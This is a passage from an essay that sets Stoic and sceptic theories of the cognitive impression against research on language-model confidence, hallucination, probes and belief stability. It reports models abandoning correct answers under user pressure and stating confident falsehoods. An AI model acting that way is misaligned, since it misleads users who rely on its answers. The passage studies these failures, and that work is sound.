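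The comparison with a calculator also makes the model look more reliable than it is. A working calculator is reliable for every sum that fits on its display, so its user can test it on a few and trust the rest. A model may be reliable about capital cities and unreliable about minor bridges, and it answers questions about both in the same fluent prose. Mallory grants that how much to trust a chatbot depends on its design and training data, and does not attempt a general theory.

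### What the reader of 1931 would need

The reader has two impressions that are easy to confuse. One is that the screen shows "1931", which she grasps in good light. The other is that the bridge opened in 1931, which is what she wanted to know.

On the externalist reading, the reader can grasp the date if a sound causal history connects the opening of the bridge to her eyes. She needs only working eyes and a clear head. But suppose two people each ask the same model about a different bridge and accept its answers in the same way. If one date came from the model's training data and the other was a guess, only one of these people has grasped a date, even if both dates are right.

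Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that a sound history is not enough. On this account, models reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already established, but do not grasp those grounds themselves. A reader has knowledge only if she understands the basis for a claim or, where she cannot, consistently assesses the reliability of her sources. Hila worries that reliable models give people less reason to do either. For the bridge, the second option is the realistic one, and it requires more of the reader than the externalist does.

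Shogry's expertise reading requires the reader to know her own limits. A tourist who has never studied the bridge, and who knows that models confuse minor bridges, should accept only that the model gave 1931 as the date. An engineering historian may recognise from the ironwork that the bridge dates from around 1930, and can accept that too. She would still need a record to establish the year.

Expertise about models helps in a different way, by showing how reliable their answers are. Suppose a librarian has checked a hundred of the model's answers about local bridges, all stated at 90%, and found ninety of them right. Like Sphaerus with the wax fruit, she has good grounds only for thinking that 1931 is likely. On Shogry's reading, then, the model's answer alone does not give any of these readers a grasp of the year. They might get one by using the answer to find the record of the bridge's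 opening.

### How readers respond to stated confidence

Readers can assess a model's response but not the reasoning or intention behind it, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes, so they mostly have only the wording to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge answers on that basis. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, and UC Irvine (2025) summarised its main result as a gap between what models know and what people think they know.

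The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table compares participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence for the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

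| Model | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while the readers did only a little better than chance. The readers also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. The size of that overestimate probably depends on the questions, which the researchers chose to cover the full range of internal confidence. The models got only 50–63% of them right, and readers might overestimate less on easier questions.

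The other 179 participants read answers that varied in length and expressed confidence. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while a third version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at judging whether they were true. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Readers can easily mistake a full explanation for the clarity that internalists look for in a cognitive impression.

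Readers gave much lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, since people who doubt an answer still need to know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

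People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not measurably better at judging the model's answers about it. They may not have been experts, so this does not refute the expertise reading. But Shogry's reader has to know her own limits, and these readers' sense of what they knew did not help them much.

A model's ordinary wording is also less informative than these chosen phrases. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, asked people to rate how assertive a model's explanations sounded. The ratings correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty.

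### Hedges, labels and checking

Hedges have to be in the right places to be useful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first hedged exactly those contributions from an AI partner that they knew were wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong contributions, down from 59%, and accepted the right ones about as often as before. When the system instead placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones, and people's acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. These people distinguished right contributions from wrong ones about as well as people who saw no hedges. Their assent followed the hedges, so they took on the system's mistakes about which contributions to doubt.

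Confidence labels outside the answer may influence readers less. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about caring for a plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about the same small difference to the ratings.

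Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently, which is one reason such figures are hard to use. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not have to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader who takes 90% to mean "already checked" has mistaken a probability for something like Carneades's tested impression.

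Showing a model's uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a model's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

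Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. When the steps were scored instead, people agreed with the model no more or less often, but they opened links on 32% of questions rather than 56% and searched on 25% rather than 34%. None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the scored steps felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, the display made them feel they had examined the impression, although the scores came from the same model as the answer.

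Outside the laboratory, readers often have little to examine. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. A program found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The real gap was probably smaller, because a manual check suggests that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms, and the saved records may have lost some of the links that users saw. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges, and did so slightly more often when the answer was hedged. The others were not necessarily credulous, because the records do not show whether anyone searched elsewhere before carrying on.

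### Readers who cannot check

The main objection to leaving assent to the reader is that it asks too much of her. People use chatbots largely for questions they cannot answer themselves. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study reported checking carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right, the score expected from guessing on yes-or-no decisions. A reader could avoid error by suspending judgement about everything she cannot check, but she would learn very little from models.

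Hila's account eases the reader's burden somewhat, because a reader who cannot assess a claim may assess its source instead. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that developers and institutions should do much of the work to make this possible. People already depend on scientists, journalists and other experts because nobody has time to master every subject, and they may come to depend on AI systems in the same way. Marchal and colleagues want such systems to demonstrate their competence, make falsifiable claims and behave with intellectual virtue. They also call for technical records of where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience.

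For the bridge, a developer could publish how often the model is right about the dates of minor structures. The answer could name the county archive and the day of the opening, so that a sceptical reader could check them. The software could also show the relevant sentence from the archive page beside the date. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked such excerpts because they showed exactly what the chatbot had taken from a source. Several had followed chatbot links to pages that did not exist, and one said she would probably not open a link if she was in a hurry.

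Even a tourist could notice from an excerpt that the model had taken its date from a page about a different bridge. But the software must copy the excerpt directly from the page. If the model writes it, the reader will again be examining the model's own output, as she was with the scored steps. Another model could compare the excerpt with the answer for her, but she would then have to decide whether to trust that model too.

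Some readers would still be unable to judge. A patient who asks a chatbot about a blood-pressure drug can grasp what is in the quoted leaflet and confirm that it gives the same dose, but she needs a doctor or pharmacist to tell her whether that dose is safe with her other medicines.

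## Whether stated confidence separates true answers from false ones

The Stoics and the sceptics agreed that a false impression can be convincing, but disagreed about whether some true impressions carry a mark that no false one could have. If a language model's confidence were such a mark, it would have an AUROC of 1 on every set of questions. A score between 0.5 and 1 means that confidence is some evidence of truth, but that a model can also be confident when it is wrong. Carneades thought roughly the same about persuasive impressions.

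### Stated confidence on questions with known answers

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The set had fifty questions of each of four kinds. Spatial questions asked, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Mathematics questions were calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. Word-lookup questions asked for things like the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The other fifty asked about things meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

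Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A single human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

This baseline is harder to beat than it looks because the random guesser's failures are so predictable. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% gets a worse score, 0.24, although it is right far more often. It is fairer to compare each model's score with the one it would have received for stating its own average accuracy on every question, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for an accuracy of *a*.

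| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

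The confidence of the two best models clearly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 did not beat the chance baseline, but its confidence still carried some information. The last three models would have done as well or better by stating the same confidence every time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

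Nearly all the models did well on the mathematics questions and stated high confidence in their answers. On the unknowable questions they tended to state 25%, which is as close to suspending judgement as a four-option format allows. They were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended. Some models declined to answer word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds. The benchmark counts a refusal as a random guess at 25%, even though a model that declines to quote a novel for copyright reasons isn't expressing doubt about the answer.

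Two hundred English questions by one writer cannot show how models behave in general. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six larger and more varied sets of questions, with an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and got 79% right. All except the smallest were underconfident about school science and reading passages, but the models were overconfident about logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, on which they averaged 58.6%.

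LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, varies difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and current age. It guesses the age at which the person will die and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance. For a one-year margin, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the actual chance was 9.6%. For a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%.

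Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it as noise, with confidence falling less than accuracy as questions get harder. So a user who sees a stated confidence of 80% can't correct it without knowing how hard the question is for the model, which she often won't know.

LifeEval also tests the kind of weaker claim that Sphaerus fell back on after mistaking wax pomegranates for real ones, because the life tables show how far off each stated probability was. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, came much closer to the actual probabilities than other models did. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with those probabilities, against 0.48 for the other models, though the life tables may have been in the training data. Across the whole study, Michael and colleagues discarded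 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

### How a good ranking can come with bad probabilities

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved mathematical problems. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On 12 August 2026 it gave each one a probability of success. It then worked on them until 1 September, with web search and with other copies of the model checking its arguments.

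Khaitan and colleagues later removed eight conjectures that already had solutions and five whose statements were faulty. The average forecast for the other 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, all with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
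| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high in every band, but their AUROC was 0.714, so solved problems tended to have higher forecasts than unsolved ones. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% every time.

Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its band, so that 0.52 became 0.048 and 0.82 became 0.375, would hardly change the order but would lower the Brier score to 0.083. Most of this improvement would come from lowering all the forecasts, since stating 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093. Both corrections use hindsight. The ranking matters more to a mathematician choosing which problems to work on, because the model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more and only five of the other 70.

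The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose problems for which its estimate was high, so it would tend to choose those it had overrated, and the study has no forecasts below 0.50 for comparison. The ranking is also uncertain because it is based on nine successes, five of which came from two arguments that each settled a group of linked problems. The study covers only one model in one field.

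These forecasts also differ from the bridge model's 90% for 1931 because they concerned answers not yet found, while the 90% concerned an answer already given. When the model failed to settle a conjecture, its mistake was about its own ability, since it had no false impression to accept. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. The problem that received the highest forecast, 0.90, came down to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

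### Whether wording follows internal confidence

Most users see no confidence figure and have to go by the wording. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the wording of a model's reasoning matches its internal confidence. A second model rated how decisive each step sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with hidden activity, and from how often ten fresh continuations agreed with the step. The faithfulness of a step is 1 minus the difference between its decisiveness and its internal confidence.

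For the two models with the fullest results, average faithfulness ranged from about 0.65 to 0.79, depending on the subject and the estimate. Wording and internal confidence therefore differed by a fifth to a third of the scale. The three estimates of internal confidence also differed for the same text. Over a whole answer, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from fresh continuations. This makes it hard to treat a model's internal confidence as a single quantity, and an internalist would have to say which of the three estimates corresponds to clarity.

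Decisive wording was a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, got 62.8% of competition mathematics problems right, with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On a set of very hard expert questions it got only 6.3% right, and its decisiveness was still 0.68.

Hesitant wording can mislead too. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained further on long pieces of written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the estimate that used hidden activity rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The further-trained version questioned and corrected itself more often in writing, presumably because it had learned to do so from its training examples, but it was no less confident by the hidden-activity estimate.

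Making models more faithful would not be enough to separate true answers from false ones. A model that firmly gives the wrong year for the bridge's opening, such as 1934, is still faithful if its internal confidence in that year is high.

Developers can instead train a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows why this often improves calibration without improving discrimination. Before such training, three open models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Training one of them with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence, lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC.

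The reason is that this kind of training adjusts only what a model already produces. The paper proves that the probability of the model stating a given figure limits the size of the adjustment for that figure. A model that nearly always states 95% rarely gets feedback on how 30% would have scored. It can reduce its average error by moving to a slightly lower figure for every answer, which is roughly what happened. On the harder of two mathematics tests, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower.

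The proposed remedy is to train the model on a wide range of confidence figures first. For each training question, the researchers collected 50 answers and scored each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each answer's confidence target was the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 were right, a right answer got a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The researchers then drew equal numbers of examples for every target value. Models that began this way had better calibration and discrimination under all five training methods tested. At least some of the poor separation therefore comes from how developers train models, and a sceptic should not treat it as permanent.

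### Why a model that cannot tell still answers

Even so, training may have limits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a model cannot tell valid statements from errors, it will produce errors. The theorem covers a *base model*, which has only learned to imitate text, and assumes that the text contains no falsehoods.

They imagine using the model to sort statements. Half of the statements come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. If there are *E* possible errors, the model counts a statement as valid when its own probability of producing that statement is greater than 1/*E*. Let *m* be the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and *V* the number of possible valid statements. Then

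error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training text. Ordinary training tends to keep *δ* small.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two kinds of sorting mistake. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the possible errors. It produces each of these with a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up at least 10% of its output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training text. If it is calibrated, about 20% of its output must be statements it rejects, each of which it rarely produces. Valid statements can account for no more than *V*/*E* of that output, so nearly all of that 20% is false. The model therefore produces errors about 30% of the time or more.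 Its sorting error *m* is 15%, the average of 10% and 20%, because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The opening date of a little-known bridge is a similar fact.

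The sceptics similarly argued that a person who cannot tell true from false but assents anyway will sometimes be wrong. Both arguments allow someone to avoid error by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database and a calculator that answers what it can look up or work out and otherwise says "I don't know", so it never makes a false statement. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A Stoic could likewise have said that holding opinions is not inevitable, because a sage can withhold assent.

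The sceptics claimed much more than the theorem does. Their fourth premise is that *every* true impression could have a false one just like it, whereas the theorem applies only to statements that a particular model cannot sort into true and false. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. Lucullus could accept the theorem, since he thought that poultry keepers could learn to tell eggs apart. The theorem also concerns only one possible mark, the probability that the model gives to a statement. It does not rule out a better mark elsewhere in the model or in the county archive.

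A model that could abstain may still have been trained to guess. Tests that don't penalise errors reward guessing, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) adds that later training destroys the base model's calibration if it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

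OpenAI's summary compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks first if only right answers count. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, which is far from the standard of the Stoic sage, who never assents to anything false.

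Kalai and colleagues want the standard tests to penalise errors and to include an instruction on how confident the model should be before it answers. This would make abstaining worthwhile, but a model can follow the instruction only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model's stated confidence often isn't lower when its answer is false. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different instructions. Between 3% and 14% of the new answers were wrong, depending on the model and the questions. This happened even when the instructions asked for accuracy. In one such case, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

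*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) plots the certainty of right and wrong answers from models that knew the correct answer. Between 9% and 43% of the errors came with high certainty, and many right answers came with low certainty. Raising the threshold for answering would therefore remove good answers and still let some of the bad ones through. Methods for reducing errors that worked well on average did particularly badly on the high-certainty errors, and a probe trained on such cases did only 1–5% better.

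Asking the same question repeatedly exposes an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model gives as its most likely reply and then repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 random samples. A detector based on agreement would give such an answer the highest possible score.

Probes measure a model's hidden activity and don't depend on its output. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, which is different from whether its answer is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may give it as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association would produce the right answer to a question about where he taught law.

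Cheang and colleagues asked two open models 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name in the question to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the probabilities of the possible answers more than it did on average for right answers, they counted the error as *associated*, meaning it came from something the model had learned about that name. They counted the other errors as *unassociated*, or closer to blind guesses. The Llama model made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

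Existing detectors distinguished unassociated errors from right answers well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were about 0.48 to 0.69, no better than chance at the low end. A model trained to refuse did so on 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but on only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the resemblance between associated errors and right answers follows from how they sorted the errors. But they found the same resemblance when they disrupted other parts of the processing. This is the closest parallel in the research to the Servilius twins, because a true answer and a false one leave almost the same traces inside the model.

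The Llama model was wrong far more often about obscure subjects than famous ones, but a probe could usually detect those errors. Its errors about famous subjects were more likely to look like knowledge. Among the least-read subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-read, the figures were 34% and 14%.

Probes also tend to work only on the kind of question they come from. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used fifty questions to compute the average difference between a model's hidden activity for right answers and for wrong ones, then scored each new answer by how far its hidden activity lay in that direction. This detected errors with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for token probabilities. But the direction for science questions was almost unrelated to the one for a test of popular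 misconceptions in two of the three models compared, and it did not transfer between the two sets of questions.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared right answers with no answer at all. The resulting direction was more consistent from question to question, but in three small models it was worse than token probabilities at picking the right answer. It mainly reflected whether the model had been given an answer, so, like the vividness of a dream, it was little help in judging truth.

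Another sort of probe identifies the source of an answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model had taken a name from memory or from a passage in its prompt. The best had an F1 score of 0.96, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but using the right one did not guarantee a correct answer. Such a probe might confirm that a model took 1931 from the archive page, but not that the page was about the right bridge.

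### Which reading of the cognitive impression fits best

The internalist reading does worst on this evidence, because high stated confidence, high token probabilities, agreement and favourable probe readings all accompany some false answers. This doesn't prove the sceptics' fourth premise, because better probes might find a difference these missed, and most studies of hidden activity used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. But it would take a remarkable improvement to get from an AUROC of 0.7, or even 0.9, to a mark that never fails.

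Externalists can explain the associated errors better. On their view, whether an answer is a grasp depends on how it is connected to the fact, so two answers can look alike inside the model even though only one is a grasp. The Obama example suggests that some correct answers are not grasps either. If a model would say "Chicago" to almost any question about Obama and a city, it is right about where he taught law much as Theon was right about Dion. The drawback is that the connection can be hidden from whoever has to judge the answer, just as Nawar's shop clerk cannot see where a banknote was printed. Brink and colleagues' probe reveals part of an answer's history, but the rest lies outside the model and has to be checked there.

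Shogry's reading, on which a sage knows what she is in a position to judge, is the most useful one for deciding when a model should answer. Models can do some of this. The best of them lower their confidence on questions they cannot answer, reasoning models' confidence closely tracks the difficulty of LifeEval, and probes usually detect when a model has no relevant association to draw on. But none of this is reliable enough to meet the standard of a sage, who must never be wrong about her own limits.

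The little-known bridge may therefore be one of the easier cases. If the model has learned nothing about it, a probe has a good chance of detecting this, and the software could withhold the date. A famous bridge could be harder. If the model gives the year construction began instead of the year the bridge opened, its answer comes from a real association with the right bridge, and detecting the mistake may require a record of the opening.

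## Whether a model's answers hold up under argument

A model can have a correct answer from a good source and still give it up in conversation. Suppose it took the date 1931 from the right page of the county archive, and the user replies, "I'm fairly sure it was 1934." If the model apologises and changes the date, it resembles an ordinary person who grasps something and then loses that grasp. The Stoics reserved firm knowledge for a grasp that no argument can overturn.

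### Why a grasp was not enough

A cognitive impression guarantees that a belief is true, but not that the person will keep it. Hensley suggests that someone who also assents to non-cognitive impressions gives other people grounds for doubting even what she has grasped. Suppose she has grasped that a tree is an oak, but also believes, wrongly, that oaks never grow beside rivers. If a companion points out the river behind the tree, her false belief gives her a reason to give up the true one. The sage is safe from this because she has no false beliefs for anyone to use against her. Firm knowledge of one thing therefore depends on a person's other beliefs.

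A stubborn person could keep her belief about the oak by ignoring the river, but her assent would not be firm, because she has a good reason to change her mind and refuses to consider it. Hensley says that no one can assent firmly to something false, either. An objection to one of the sage's beliefs would have to show a fault in the circumstances, her state of mind or the impression, and she is an expert at checking all three.

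The Stoics thought that this took training. Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives that R. D. Hicks translated in 1925, lists four virtues that belong to dialectic, the art of discussing things by question and answer (7.46–47):

- *Freedom from precipitancy* is knowing when to assent to an impression and when to hold back.
- *Wariness* is a strong presumption against what seems probable at the moment, so as not to be taken in by it.
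- *Irrefutability* is strength in argument, which keeps a person from being brought over to the opposite side.
- *Earnestness* is the habit of referring impressions to right reason.

An older translation on the website Attalus calls the second virtue "discretion" and describes it as keeping people from yielding to an irrelevant argument. In either translation, irrefutability is a skill, and a stubborn person lacks it because she can't say what is wrong with the objection. Diogenes Laertius adds that without dialectic even a wise man could not avoid defeat in argument, since he needs it to recognise what is merely plausible or ambiguously worded.

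Freedom from haste matters here as much as strength in argument, because a model that gives way too easily to a user's objection has assented to it too quickly. When a user says that the bridge opened in 1934, the remark is a new impression, and a model that changes its answer has assented to that impression.

### A measure of belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured something close to the problem of the oak and the river in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their example is a model that is equally confident in "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

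They start from a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. A belief is stable, on his account, if it stays sufficiently probable given any other claim that the person does not disbelieve. One failure is enough to make it unstable. Dies and colleagues instead count how often the belief survives. If *t* is the threshold for belief, the *graded stability* of a belief *P* is

*γ*(*P*) = (number of other claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other claims *x*),

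where *x* ranges over every other claim that the model either believes or suspends judgement about.

Suppose the bridge model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and there are ten other claims that the model does not reject. Seven of them, such as "the bridge is made of steel", leave the probability of 1931 above 0.5. The other three bring it below 0.5: that the plaque reads 1934, that work began in 1932, and that the engineer's first bridge opened in 1933. The belief stays above the threshold for seven of the ten claims, so its stability is 0.7. A date for some other event might also have a probability of 0.9 but a stability of 1.0.

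The model is right to doubt 1931 if it takes seriously the claim that work began in 1932. Its mistake is not rejecting that claim. So a low score can reveal a fault in another of the model's beliefs, as with the woman and her oak. The score is crude in other ways, since a fall to 0.49 counts the same as a fall to 0.02, and the steel counts as much as the plaque.

To find out what a model believes, Dies and colleagues trained a probe on its hidden activity, using statements that were true, false or neither. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so a model should have no basis for classing them as true or false. The probe gives each new statement a probability of being in each class. A statement counts as believed if its most probable class is "true", disbelieved if it is "false", and suspended if it is "neither". The threshold *t*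 is the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements, and it ranged from 0.36 to 0.56. A second probe, applied to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", estimated the probability of each belief *P* given each other claim *x*.

They tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They tested each belief against more than a thousand other claims. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

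A belief's probability only partly predicted its stability, explaining 46% of the variation for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words in the median model. Part of the unexplained variation was systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. The correlations were positive for 99.0% of pairs of models but weak, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the shared statements and the shared method may account for some of the agreement.

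They then tested whether stability predicted how the model would respond to challenges. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they recorded how much the probability of the model's first answer had changed. On average, it changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

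The effect was small, with a median difference of between one and three percentage points per challenge, depending on the subject. The 95% interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations, was entirely positive in 11, and was entirely negative in one. The measure also counts movement in both directions, so a belief that became stronger when challenged would count as having moved.

The scores depend on the method. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but moved most scores closer to 1, and one of the simpler probes gave weaker results throughout. A stability of 0.7 therefore means little except in comparison with other scores from the same method. The challenges also contained no arguments, and a user who says "I'm not convinced" gives the model no reason to think it is wrong.

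### Yielding to pressure and yielding to reasons

Models often change their answers without being given a reason. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simply asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and that 15–34% changed when users asserted something false. Even o3, an older reasoning model that did best when asked only once, gave up correct judgements in 18% of trials.

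A model that never changed its answers would keep all its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) therefore measures two behaviors separately. *Unsupported yielding* is giving up a right answer when the user says, "I think the answer is [a wrong one]. Are you sure?" *Rational updating* is correcting a wrong answer after reading a reference note with supporting evidence. The paper tests four small open models on four sets of questions. In one condition, the user presents the same note as her own opinion.

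| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user presented the note as her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
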